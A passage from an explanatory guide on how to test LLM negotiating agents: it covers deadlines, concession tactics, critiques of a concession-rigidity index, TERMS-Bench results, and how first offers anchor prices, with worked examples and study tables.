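|---|---|---|
| Seconds, stated once | 20 | 20 |
| Messages, stated once | 95 | 20 |
| Seconds, updated every turn | 95 | 20 |

This agent can respond to a deadline but doesn't use one that is stated only once, in seconds. If the copies also get the remaining time wrong in that version, the agent probably needs a clock. If they get it right, the agent can work out the remaining time when asked, but while bargaining it either doesn't work it out or doesn't act on it.

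If an agent accepts 20 per cent in all six versions and its copies can identify how much time is left, the agent is ignoring the deadline. If the countdown raises acceptance equally under both limits, the agent is reacting to the mention of time rather than the amount left.

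## Reading concessions and replies to the counterpart's offers

An agent can also respond to what the counterpart does during the talks. A tester can calculate each side's concessions from the offer record, which lists every demand and counteroffer by round. The agent's concessions alone show only the shape of its concession curve. To find out whether the agent was responding to the counterpart, the tester needs both sides' concessions, and usually data from more than one counterpart.

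### Conceding by the clock or in reply

Programmers wrote concession rules for negotiating software long before language models could bargain. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) sorted such rules, which they called tactics, into three families. A time-dependent tactic calculates the next demand from the time that has passed. A resource-dependent tactic uses another limited resource, such as money, and a behaviour-dependent tactic uses the counterpart's recent offers.

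For an agent that asks for a share of 100 units, their main time-dependent tactic comes to

demand = opening − (opening − reservation) × (t ÷ T)^(1/β),

where "opening" is the first demand, "reservation" is the lowest share the agent would accept, t is the time used so far, T is the deadline and β sets the shape of the curve. Suppose the agent opens at 90, would accept 30 and has ten rounds.

| Rounds used | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
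|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 89.9 | 72.0 | 42.8 |
| 5 | 88.1 | 60.0 | 37.8 |
| 7 | 79.9 | 48.0 | 34.1 |
| 9 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Faratin and colleagues call a tactic "Boulware" if β is below 1 and "conceder" if β is above 1. A Boulware agent holds its demand until time has almost run out, then concedes as much as it can.

Later papers can reverse these labels. Shah and colleagues write the same exponent with e instead of β, but they call e < 1 the conceder and e > 1 Boulware. Their formula contradicts this, because if e is 0.2, the exponent is 5, and halfway to the deadline the agent has covered only 3 per cent of the distance to its reservation price. Putting the halfway point into the formula is a quick way to check any paper's labels, since a late conceder will have covered much less than half the distance.

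The best-known behaviour-dependent tactic is tit-for-tat, which copies the counterpart's last move. *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* (1997), by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, explains that an agent can copy a concession in absolute or relative terms. Suppose the agent is asking for 80 when the counterpart raises its offer from 20 to 25. In absolute terms, the agent gives up 5 units and asks for 75. In relative terms, it multiplies its demand by 20 ÷ 25 and asks for 64, so it gives up 16 units in return for 5. Another version averages the counterpart's moves over several rounds.

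An agent can also mix tactics. If it weights a time-dependent tactic three times as heavily as absolute tit-for-tat, its first reply returns a quarter of whatever the counterpart has just conceded.

A purely time-dependent agent bases its demands on its deadline and its own reservation price, not on the counterpart's offers. It uses those offers only to decide when to accept, which it does as soon as an offer is at least as good for it as the demand it was about to make. Such an agent could do well in a test that changes its deadline and still fail one that changes the counterpart's behaviour.

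The Boulware agent could also fail a fallback test because of when its demand is measured. If its fallback rises from 30 to 50, its demand after five rounds rises from 88.1 to 88.8. Nash's formula predicts a rise of 10, so the responsiveness ratio is about 0.06. After nine rounds, the demand rises from 54.6 to 66.4, and the ratio is 1.2. The agent follows the same rule throughout, but a tester who looked only at the first half of the talks would call it unresponsive.

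### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat curve is correct play for an agent with almost no room to concede, or for one whose counterpart's offers reveal nothing new. The Boulware agent can also produce a flat curve, because its first five demands barely move. If the counterpart gives in during round five, the negotiation ends before the agent's demands drop sharply.

A flat curve can also come from an agent that responds closely to a counterpart that isn't conceding. *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2011) tested 13 negotiating programs against two fixed opponents, one that always demanded its own best outcome and one that lowered its demands steadily until the deadline. It calculated each program's concession rate from the lowest demand the program made. A rate of 0 means the program never conceded,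 and 1 means it went all the way down to what the opponent's best outcome would have given it.

| Program | Against the steady conceder | Against the opponent that never moved |
|---|---|---|
| Hardliner (never concedes) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Boulware (β = 0.2) | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Against the opponent that never changed its offer, tit-for-tat was practically indistinguishable from a program that never concedes. The two behaved differently only when the opponent started conceding.

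The Boulware program's concession rates could mislead a tester. The program ignores its opponent's offers, yet its concession rate was 0.14 against an opponent that conceded and 1.00 against one that didn't move. This is probably because a conceding opponent soon makes an offer worth accepting, so the talks end before the program has moved far, while talks with an unmoving opponent run until the deadline. Baarslag and colleagues classed the program as an "inverter", meaning that it is tough on soft opponents and soft on tough ones. That label describes the outcome, but it doesn't show that the program's demands were replies to its opponent's offers. To check that, a tester has to compare the program's demands against each opponent in the same round.

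Holding out also risks losing deals, and the risk depends on the opponent. When Faratin and colleagues ran their tactics against each other with long deadlines, agents that conceded at a roughly constant pace earned more on average than Boulware agents, which the researchers had expected to do best. The Boulware agents got good terms when they reached a deal, but they reached far fewer deals than the others.

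### The Concession-Rigidity Index

Shah and colleagues tried to reduce a whole concession curve to one number. They fitted the curve

offer = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

to each side's offers, where x is the turn. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the fitted offers start near one level, move, and settle near another. The middle of the movement is d, its full size is 2|b|, a sets how abrupt it is and c affects when it happens. Their Concession-Rigidity Index (CRI) is

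CRI = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|a| × T),

where T is the number of turns. The fraction 1.32 ÷ |a| stands for the length of the period of fast concession. A score near 1 means that the agent made its concessions in one short burst, and a score near 0 means that it conceded steadily.

The index doesn't include the size of the movement, b. Suppose two sellers each open at $240,000, hold, lower their price halfway through six turns and then hold again. One drops by $100 and the other by $10,000. If the drops are equally abrupt, with |a| = 1.5, both sellers score 1 − 1.32 ÷ 9 = 0.85, even though the second conceded a hundred times as much.

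The CRI can't be identified for a seller that never changes its offer, which is the agent a tester most wants to catch. The fitted curve must be flat, which happens if b is 0. But then a can take any value without changing the fit, and every value gives a different CRI. Software will still print a number, but it may depend only on where the search for the best fit began.

The paper also derives the constant 1.32 from the points where the speed of concession is half its peak, but those points are 1.76 ÷ |a| apart. A width of 1.32 ÷ |a| corresponds to two thirds of the peak speed. Correcting this would lower every score without changing their order. The paper gives the range of the index as 0 to 1, but the formula turns negative when |a| × T is below 1.32, which describes a slow and even concession.

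Shah and colleagues calculated the index for the house sale in which neither side had a special advantage, including median scores for when the parties could talk freely.

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 |

When people could exchange only numbers, they scored 0.60 as buyers and 0.65 as sellers, and all four model buyers again scored much lower. If the index measured rigidity as this reference defines it, people would be more rigid than nearly all the models. The paper interprets the human scores as strategic patience, so by that reading a high score isn't a fault.

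The rigidity index can be badly wrong, as it was for GPT-4.1-mini's buyer. According to the paper, this buyer had the flattest concession curve of all. Its fitted anchor and the median sale price were both $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept. It barely moved and got the best price available, yet it received the lowest rigidity score in the table, and the paper calls it over-compliant. Small movements can also change a score considerably, because four parameters are fitted to at most five or six offers.

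The appendix offers a revised index, CRI*, and says that it takes the size of the concessions into account. The revision starts from the speed of concession,

s(x) = |ab| × [1 − tanh²(ax − c)],

and divides it by its own highest value during the talks. It then measures how long the result stays above a threshold such as 0.1. But both the speed and its highest value contain the factor |b|, so b cancels in the division. If the burst of concession falls entirely within the talks, the revised index with that threshold is

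CRI* = 1 − 3.64 ÷ (|a| × T),

the old index with a different constant. Both sellers in the example now score 0.60. For the seller who never moves, the calculation requires dividing zero by zero.

The paper also describes rigidity more simply, as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats its previous offer. The formula calculates something else, but this share would be more useful because an agent that never moves would score 1. A tester could report it with the total conceded, as a percentage of the surplus. Neither figure would show whether the agent was responding to the counterpart, because both cover only the agent's side of the record.

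### A counterpart that concedes quickly, slowly or never

A better test keeps the counterpart's opening offer the same and varies its later offers. The agent and a scripted counterpart have 100 units to divide, and the counterpart opens by offering the agent 20. This version of the matched-pair design has three arms, in which the counterpart then raises its offer by 8 units a round, by 2, or not at all. The table gives the demands that three imaginary agents make in the first four rounds, each time after hearing the counterpart's offer.

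| Counterpart's offers | Clock-follower | Matcher | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick: 20, 28, 36, 44 | 80, 76, 72, 68 | 80, 72, 64, 56 | 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Slow: 20, 22, 24, 26 | 80, 76, 72, 68 | 80, 78, 76, 74 | 80, 77, 74, 71 |
| Never: 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80, 76, 72, 68 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80, 76, 72, 68 |

All three agents open at 80, as they should, because the arms are still identical at that point.

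The matcher's curve is flat in the arm where the counterpart makes no concessions to match, and the exploiter's is flat in the arm where the counterpart concedes generously. The clock-follower's curve is never flat, yet it is the only one of the three that ignores the counterpart. Someone who saw only the bottom row couldn't tell the clock-follower from the exploiter and would probably call the matcher rigid.

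A regression puts a number on the dependence:

own concession = m + r × (counterpart's latest concession) + s × (round).

The coefficient r is the number of extra units the agent gives up for each extra unit the counterpart has just given up. It is 0 for the clock-follower, 1 for the matcher and −0.5 for the exploiter. The coefficient s is 0 in this example because none of the three agents speeds up or slows down its concessions as the rounds pass.

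The regression has to include the round because both sides may concede faster as a deadline approaches. Suppose two of the Boulware agents with β = 0.2 bargain with each other. In rounds six to nine, each gives up 2.8, 5.4, 9.6 and 15.8 units. Because their concessions match, they appear to be reciprocating, although neither reads the other's offers. A straight-line effect of the round won't fully capture this curve, so estimating a separate average for every round is safer. This works with the three scripts because the counterpart's pace differs between arms within the same round.

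In later rounds, an agent that has already conceded a lot in the quick arm may have less left to concede, which lowers r. The reply in round two avoids this problem because every run has the same history up to the counterpart's second offer. For later rounds, the tester can add the agent's previous demand to the regression. Demands from the same run also depend on one another, so the number of runs affects the precision of r more than the number of demands does.

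To claim that an agent ignores the counterpart, the tester needs an equivalence test on r. With a margin of 0.1, the agent's replies to concessions of 8 and 0 could differ by at most 0.8 units.

Some agents will accept an offer before the fourth round, most often in the quick arm. Accepting early is also a response, so the tester should record it separately. The counterpart's wording should be the same in every arm except for the numbers. If it says "I'm trying to be flexible" only when it concedes, the agent may be reacting to that sentence rather than to the new offer.

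### Which way the reply should go

For this test, the instructions should leave the agent uncertain about the counterpart's fallback, so that it has something to learn from the counterpart's offers. If the offers contain no new information, r = 0 can be correct.

Suppose the agent's own fallback is 10, and the counterpart's is either 10 or 50 with equal probability. The agent makes one final demand, and the counterpart accepts anything that leaves it at least its fallback. A demand for 50 will always succeed. A demand for 90 succeeds only if the counterpart's fallback is 10, and otherwise the agent gets 10. If p is the probability that the counterpart's fallback is 10, a demand for 90 pays on average

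90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 80p,

which is more than 50 when p is above one half. Now suppose that counterparts with poor fallbacks tend to concede faster. If a quick series of concessions raises p to 0.8, the agent should ask for 90, which pays 74 on average. If the counterpart hasn't moved and p falls to 0.2, asking for 90 pays only 26, so the agent should ask for 50. The best demand is higher after a generous counterpart than after a stubborn one.

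In earlier rounds, the agent may have a reason to do the opposite. A counterpart that plays tit-for-tat stops conceding when the agent stops, so the agent may gain by answering each concession with one of its own. Sierra and colleagues point out that two tit-for-tat agents without a time limit could negotiate forever. An agent that accounts for this might concede first so that the counterpart starts conceding too.

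So in theory the demands must depend on informative offers, but r need not be positive. The programs that Baarslag and colleagues tested suggest that exploiting can work well. The four best performers in a 2010 competition all conceded very little to the steady conceder, with rates from 0.02 to 0.20, and tit-for-tat was the only matcher among the 13 programs. But how well a tactic does in a tournament depends on who else enters, and a different tactic might have done better in a field full of matchers.

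The two motives can also cancel. A quick concession might give an agent reason both to hold firm and to reward the counterpart, so that it ends up conceding at its usual pace. Its r would then be near zero even though it took the concession into account. In the final round, there is no later round for a reward to influence. If the agent makes the last demand and has learned that weaker counterparts usually concede faster, its demand should be higher in the quick arm than in the never arm. A tester who wants a directional prediction should use that demand, under rules that let the agent ask for more than it did before.

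### TERMS-Bench: six kinds of counterpart

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues had 13 models bargain over the price of a single item against a simulated counterpart, for at most ten rounds. Each model played 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination of six kinds of counterpart and three kinds of situation. A profitable deal was possible in two of the situations, one of which had an unusually hurried counterpart. In the third, no price suited both sides. The models played buyer and seller equally often and opened half of the negotiations. They all faced the same cases, with the same private values and random draws in the simulator.

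The counterpart has a private reservation price, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In each round it may accept, leave or make a counteroffer. A counteroffer covers some fraction of the distance left to its reservation price, and this fraction shrinks when the model has recently made generous concessions. If the model has been giving up 10 per cent of the price range per move, the fraction falls by 3 percentage points for the mildest counterpart and by 26 for the harshest.

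The six kinds differ in how strongly the counterpart reacts to the model's recent moves and in what its messages reveal.

| Counterpart | Reaction to the model's recent moves | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Weaker; its private type matters more | Reflect its stance |
| Taciturn | Same as Candid | Noncommittal |
| Expressive | Strong | Reflect its stance |
| Strategic | Same as Expressive | Noncommittal |
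| Stochastic | Moderate, with very noisy prices | Weakly related to its stance |
| Adversarial | Very strong; 80 per cent are aggressive | Negative and pressuring |

The right way to concede depends on the counterpart's stance. When a model has just held firm (moved by less than 10 per cent of the price range), the odds that a Candid counterpart accepts an offer it can afford rise by about half if it is conciliatory and fall by about 40 per cent if it is aggressive. But an aggressive counterpart also exploits rapid concessions more than the others do, so a model does best against it by conceding in measured steps.

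The table compares some of the models with the three fixed concession rules described earlier, in negotiations where a profitable deal was possible.

| Agent | Deals closed (%) | Share of the surplus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 69 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 61 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9 | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 19 |
| Fixed rule, 30 per cent | 99.9 | 39 |
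| Fixed rule, 10 per cent | 94.5 | 29 |
| Fixed rule, 1 per cent | 92.2 | 27 |

Twelve of the 13 models closed more than 95 per cent of the possible deals, so they weren't holding out for terms the counterpart could never accept. But a high deal rate is very weak evidence that an agent responds to offers. The 1 per cent rule concedes very little and can't react to anything, yet it closed 92 per cent, presumably because the counterpart made most of the concessions.

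A low deal rate is just as hard to interpret, because an agent can miss deals by leaving too early as well as by being too rigid. The project's website says low rates indicate "over-rigid agents", but in a related set of 192 commercial scenarios, GPT-4o-mini walked away 66 per cent of the time, which the researchers describe as over-cautious.

### One style for every counterpart

Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five styles according to the shape of their offers, how often they were the side that accepted, and how much they earned from their deals. Some models anchored and held, some anchored and then conceded, some stayed near the middle, and the rest were "accepters" or "refusers". Models differed from each other much more than a single model varied across the six kinds of counterpart, and no model changed style with the kind of counterpart.

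The design could produce much of this pattern, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the models concede by habit. Each stance is equally likely for all five kinds of counterpart (Candid, Taciturn, Expressive, Strategic and Stochastic). A model could hold firm against every conciliatory counterpart and concede steadily to every aggressive one, and its average curve might still look similar for all five kinds. Comparing the curves by stance would be more informative than comparing them by kind.

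Zhang and colleagues' simulator also allows only concessions, so a model that discovers in round four that the counterpart is desperate can only slow its concessions or stop making them. If it has already conceded too much, it can't take anything back, and its offers may look the same as those of a model that noticed nothing.

A tester also cannot simply run the earlier regression on these negotiations, because the counterpart's concessions partly depend on the model's previous ones. The value of r would mix the model's replies to the counterpart with the counterpart's replies to the model. The three fixed scripts avoid this because their offers stay the same whatever the agent does.

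The models' stated beliefs give more direct evidence. In every round, each model estimated the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance. For all the leading models, the combined error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, mostly because of poor guesses about stance, so they were apparently learning little from the growing record of offers. However, these errors don't directly show how the models set their demands, and more accurate beliefs didn't reliably bring better results. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but took only 60 per cent of the surplus, about the same as several models with larger errors.

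### Reacting to words

Comparing paired counterparts separates a model's reactions to words from its reactions to prices. Candid and Taciturn counterparts follow the same economic rules, and so do Expressive and Strategic ones. Within each pair, one counterpart's messages reflect its stance and the other's are noncommittal. Since the messages never change the counterpart's prices, a model that uses them well should do at least as well with the informative counterpart as with the noncommittal one.

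All 13 models did worse with them. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and the 95 per cent interval excluded zero for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle. Most models earned the least against the Adversarial counterpart, but that counterpart was also tougher on price.

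The loss is evidence that these models do not follow a fixed script, because their behaviour changed with the messages, even if it changed for the worse. An agent can therefore be too sensitive to tone while making poor use of the offers, and a test that varies tone and offers together would not separate the two faults.

The size of the effect depends on what other information the model has. When the researchers retested 11 of the models with price data for 831 Amazon products, the loss from informative messages shrank for all of them, typically by about 4 points. A public reference price probably gave them a firmer basis for bargaining than the counterpart's tone.

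### Failing to infer and failing to act

A model that makes poor use of the counterpart's offers may infer the wrong things from them, or it may infer the right things and fail to act on them. Zhang and colleagues separated these cases by giving models more information while keeping the negotiations the same. In the basic condition, the model received only the prices and messages. In another, it also received the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the counterpart's possible types in each round. In the last, it was given the counterpart's actual reservation price, urgency and stance. The researchers also calculated the earnings of a near-optimal policy that has access to the simulator's rules but not the counterpart's type.

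The gap between a model's basic earnings and those of the near-optimal policy then splits into three parts. The gain from the ideal observer's probabilities measures poor inference. The further gain from learning the actual type measures the uncertainty that even ideal inference leaves. Whatever remains is a failure to act well on full information. The table gives each part as a percentage of the model's own gap. (The paper states most of these figures, and the rest follow because the parts add up to 100.)

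| Model | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6 | 8 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 130 | −31 |

GPT-4o-mini recovered only 2 per cent of its gap when it knew everything about the counterpart. Giving it the ideal observer's probabilities lowered its earnings, so its problem wasn't a lack of information. Earnings alone can't show whether its demands stayed the same when it learned the counterpart's type or changed in unhelpful ways.

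Once Claude Opus 4.7 knew the counterpart's type, it did better than the near-optimal policy. This was possible because the policy didn't know the type and uses a coarse grid of prices and beliefs. So the model can adjust profitably when told plainly whom it is facing, even though its style was steady across the six kinds of counterpart. It had trouble deciding how to bargain while the type was uncertain, and correct probabilities barely helped. These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may handle such uncertainty better.

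A tester can borrow this idea for the test with three scripts. If an agent replies the same way whether the counterpart concedes quickly, slowly or never, the tester can add two versions of the script with no concessions, one stating that the counterpart's fallback is 10 and the other that it is 50. If the agent asks for much more when the fallback is 10, it can use the information but doesn't infer it from offers. If its demands still don't change, yet it states the fallback correctly when asked in a copy of the conversation, it is ignoring the counterpart's position even when it doesn't have to infer anything.

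## Checking the pull of first offers

An agent can learn from the counterpart's offers, but it may also react to a number just because it came first. Its later demands may then follow the first number spoken more closely than they follow its own payoffs. A tester can check for this by changing the first number the agent hears. The agent may also open with the same demand in every situation, which a tester can check by looking at what it asks for before it has heard any offer.

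People have the second fault. Galinsky and Mussweiler found in 2001 that negotiators do better when they make the first offer. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014), a paper on anchoring as a bargaining tactic, adds that people often adjust too little away from an anchor, even when the number is completely arbitrary.

### An opening demand that never changes

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, ran 100 simulated sales in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained against copies of themselves. The seller's cost varied randomly between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80, and each side knew only its own figure. The seller always made the first offer, and its opening prices clustered at a few round numbers, especially 50, whatever its cost. An opening can also come straight from the instructions, as did the $225,000 that GPT-4.1-mini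 first offered as the buyer in Shah and colleagues' house sale.

Opening at the same price whatever the cost can be the right choice. Suppose a seller can make only one offer and knows that buyers' values are spread evenly between 60 and 80. A price of 60 always sells. A price of 62 earns 2 more per sale but loses one buyer in ten, so a seller with a cost of 40 would average 22 × 0.9 = 19.8, compared with 20 at the lower price. Sellers with lower costs would lose even more by raising the price, so 60 is the best price for every cost from 20 to 40. The sellers in the experiment didn't have this information, and a seller that knows only its own cost has some reason to ask for more when that cost is higher. But a tester can get a clear prediction by including higher costs, since the best single offer at a cost of 50 is 65.

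Openings do vary in some studies. In Liang and Xu's wholesale negotiations, only the buyer knew whether it expected to sell about 80 units or about 40. Buyers that moved first asked for 77.8 units on average when they expected high demand and 41.6 when they expected low demand. Sellers that moved first had no private information to base an opening on, and they proposed 60.5 units on average.

### When a first offer deserves attention

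A first offer can reveal something about the sender's reservation price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and knows that sellers in this market open at ⅔ × cost + 25, as in the sealed-offer game described earlier. An opening price of 45 then reveals a cost of 30, and an opening price of 65 reveals a cost of 60. If the two sides split the gain equally, they settle at 60 in the first case and 75 in the second. The final price rises by 0.75 for each unit increase in the opening price, even though the buyer hasn't made any mistake.

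The first offer also affects its sender's later offers. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, each counteroffer closes part of the remaining gap to the counterpart's reservation price. If each closes a quarter of the gap, about 32 per cent of any difference in the first price remains after four counteroffers (0.75 to the fourth power). An agent that accepted the fifth price would therefore pay 3.2 more if the first price had been 10 higher, even if it had no record of the first price. The simulator randomises how harsh the counterpart's first offer is, so a model can't work out the exact reservation price from that offer alone, but the offer remains partly informative.

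A link between first and final prices can come from inference, from the sender's own later offers, or from anchoring. Only anchoring is a fault in the agent that received the offer.

### Drawing the first price at random

A tester can remove the first two causes by drawing the first price at random, telling the agent that the price is random, and keeping the counterpart's later behaviour the same.

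Suppose the agent is buying an item that costs the seller 40. The item is worth 90 to the agent in half the runs and 110 in the other half, and both sides know the cost and the value. They have six rounds, and a coin toss decides who makes the final offer. Before the talks, a computer draws a first price of either 80 or 120. The agent's instructions include this passage: "A computer drew this price at random. The seller did not choose it, and you cannot accept it."

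The agent can't accept the first price in this test because being able to accept 80 would give it a real option to buy at 80, and so a good reason to pay less than after a first price of 120. The first price is drawn at random, even though the agent knows the seller's cost, because a seller that chose to open at 120 might be unusually stubborn.

The scripted seller names no price after its first offer, so later offers can't affect the final price. It refuses the agent's first three bids and accepts the fourth if that bid covers the seller's cost, so any final price is the agent's own fourth bid. The agent doesn't know this script. Suppose the average final prices are as follows.

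| | First price 80 | First price 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Item worth 90 to the agent | 61 | 73 |
| Item worth 110 to the agent | 63 | 75 |

The pull of the first offer is

change in final price ÷ change in first price = 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3.

The agent's bids should not respond to a first offer that the agent has enough information to identify as meaningless, but they move by 0.3 for each unit of change in that offer. This is three times their response to the item's value to the agent: when that value rises by 20, the bids rise by only 2, or 0.1 per unit. Nash's formula predicts 0.5 per unit, with a price of 65 when the item is worth 90 and 75 when it is worth 110.

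With 100 runs in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 6, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.27 to 0.33 for the pull of the first price and 0.04 to 0.16 for the response to value. The tester would need an equivalence test, with a margin of perhaps 0.05, to call a pull near 0 negligible.

A further arm, in which the seller appears to have chosen the first price, can measure how much the agent infers from first offers. If the pull is 0.5 there and 0.3 with the random draw, the agent sensibly gives the number more weight when it might contain information, but still gives it some weight when it contains none. In the random-draw arm, the tester should also ask a copy of the agent, "Who chose the first price?" If the copy answers "the seller", the agent missed the instruction, and its response to the price may still be an inference.

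The result may depend on how sure the agent is of its own payoffs. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman on numerical estimates, in which models with low confidence followed anchors even when the models' own estimates were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them. An agent that ignores the random price when its instructions value the item at exactly 90 might follow it when the instructions give only a rough range, so a tester should try both kinds of instructions.

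With an open-weight model, the tester can also look at the probabilities behind the first bid. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. The answers mostly shifted toward the anchor, but the size of the shift varied widely between models. In a negotiation, this method works best for the agent's first reply, before the runs diverge.

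### Car sales with ten terms

The ten terms in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales were the price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side had its own randomly drawn weights for these terms, and its payoff was the weighted sum. Its reservation value was the payoff from the worst contract it was allowed to sign, so almost any permitted deal was better than none.

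The main experiment used Qwen3-235B on both sides, with 100 negotiations for each of four information conditions. In the table, 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
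| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right about more than 70 per cent of the priorities they attributed to sellers in their written reasoning. But when models gave the other side something it wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own top priorities in return. Sellers were especially accommodating.

The researchers then asked what determined the price in 123 completed sales of a sedan. The final price was only weakly related to how much the buyer or the seller cared about price, but strongly related to the first price either side proposed. Concessions on other terms hardly affected it. The average price differed by less than $1,000 between sales where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior and sales where the buyer did. A seller that used its payoffs to set the price would have asked for a higher price in return for giving these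 up.

What the other side infers from a first offer is a weaker explanation for the offer's pull here than in most studies. The permitted price ranges for a sedan were fixed, so the other side couldn't use an opening price to learn a reservation price that varied between sales. It could learn how much weight the sender put on price, but if it had done so and responded, final prices should have followed that weight more closely than they did.

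Some of the link between first and final prices, however, may come from the format of the offers instead of from anchoring. An agent making a counteroffer listed only the terms it wanted to change, and the software carried over the rest from the previous offer. A price that nobody brought up again would stay the same until the end. Price also made up only 17 per cent of the buyer's payoff, so buyers often had more to gain by arguing about other terms. A tester could check this by requiring both sides to restate every term in every offer.

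The agents chose their own openings, so the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. It also compared the price with each side's weight on price individually. In a negotiation over several terms, the efficient price depends on which side cares more about price, so the difference between the two weights would be a better predictor.

Cosentino and colleagues also had both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed pairs the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 per cent. A replication with DeepSeek-R1 produced a similar result for informed sellers. The buyer's payoff rose from 0.640 to 0.710, and the seller's fell from 0.411 to 0.395. The replication doesn't include the comparison between first and final prices, so that finding comes from only one model.

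### Correlations between opening and final offers

Two other studies found strong correlations between opening and final offers, but both correlations could arise without anchoring.

When buyers made the first offer in Liang and Xu's study, the correlation between opening and final terms was 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for payment. But the buyer's opening offer and the best contract both depended on the buyer's private demand. Each unit cost 30 to make and sold for 60, so it was worth ordering only if the chance of selling it was at least one half. This made the most profitable order the average demand, which was 80 units for one type of buyer and 40 for the other. If every buyer opened near its own best quantity and every pair settled close to it, the correlation would be very high even without anchoring. The correlations were weaker when the seller opened without knowing the buyer's type,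 which fits this explanation. Calculating the correlations separately for each type of buyer would be more informative.

Ríos and colleagues measured each price as a fraction of the distance from the seller's cost to the buyer's value:

(price − cost) ÷ (value − cost).

On this scale, the rank correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers interpret this as strong anchoring that better reasoning hasn't removed.

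The scale can produce such a correlation by itself. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every game ends at 45, whatever the seller's cost and the buyer's value. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the scaled opening is 0.75 and the scaled final price is 0.63. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.13. Across the experiment's full range of costs and values, the rank correlation would be above 0.9, even though neither unscaled price changed. Since many of the actual openings were at or near 50, this effect could account for much of the result. Correlating the unscaled prices would avoid the problem, although the seller's opening could still contain information about its cost.

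### Openings that the researchers influenced

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over 161 products from online classified ads, twice for each product. The researchers told some sellers to open above their target price, without naming a number. In a third condition, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. A payoff of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, and a negative payoff means it paid more than the researchers counted as acceptable, a limit the agents didn't know.

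| Buyer | No instruction to open high | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The first two buyers faced GPT-4o as the seller, and the other two faced Qwen2.5. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Without a warning, o1 and GPT-4o lost about the same amount to high openings (0.40 and 0.38). With a warning, o1 lost only 0.20 while GPT-4o still lost 0.32, so o1 resisted the tactic better only when it knew about it. Because o1 got better prices than GPT-4o in every condition, someone looking only at the high openings could mistake its better prices there for resistance to anchors. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 with and without the warning.

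*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) studied anchoring outside bargaining and likewise found that reasoning reduced it more than other remedies did, though no remedy eliminated it.

The warning doesn't rule out inference. A buyer that takes an opening price as evidence should discount it after learning that the seller has inflated it, and o1 may have been better at this. The instruction may also have made sellers firmer later in the talks. In one example, an apartment's opening price rose by $200, from $2,550 to $2,750, but its final price rose by $300, from $2,150 to $2,450. Something besides the opening price, perhaps a firmer seller or chance, probably contributed to the larger increase.

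In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues came closer to the random test by setting the seller's first price for a camera themselves and comparing $550 with $520. The last column is the difference in average deal price divided by the $30 difference in first price.

| Buyer | First price $520 | First price $550 | Change per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
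| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $432.10 | $444.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $455.40 | $470.20 | 0.49 |
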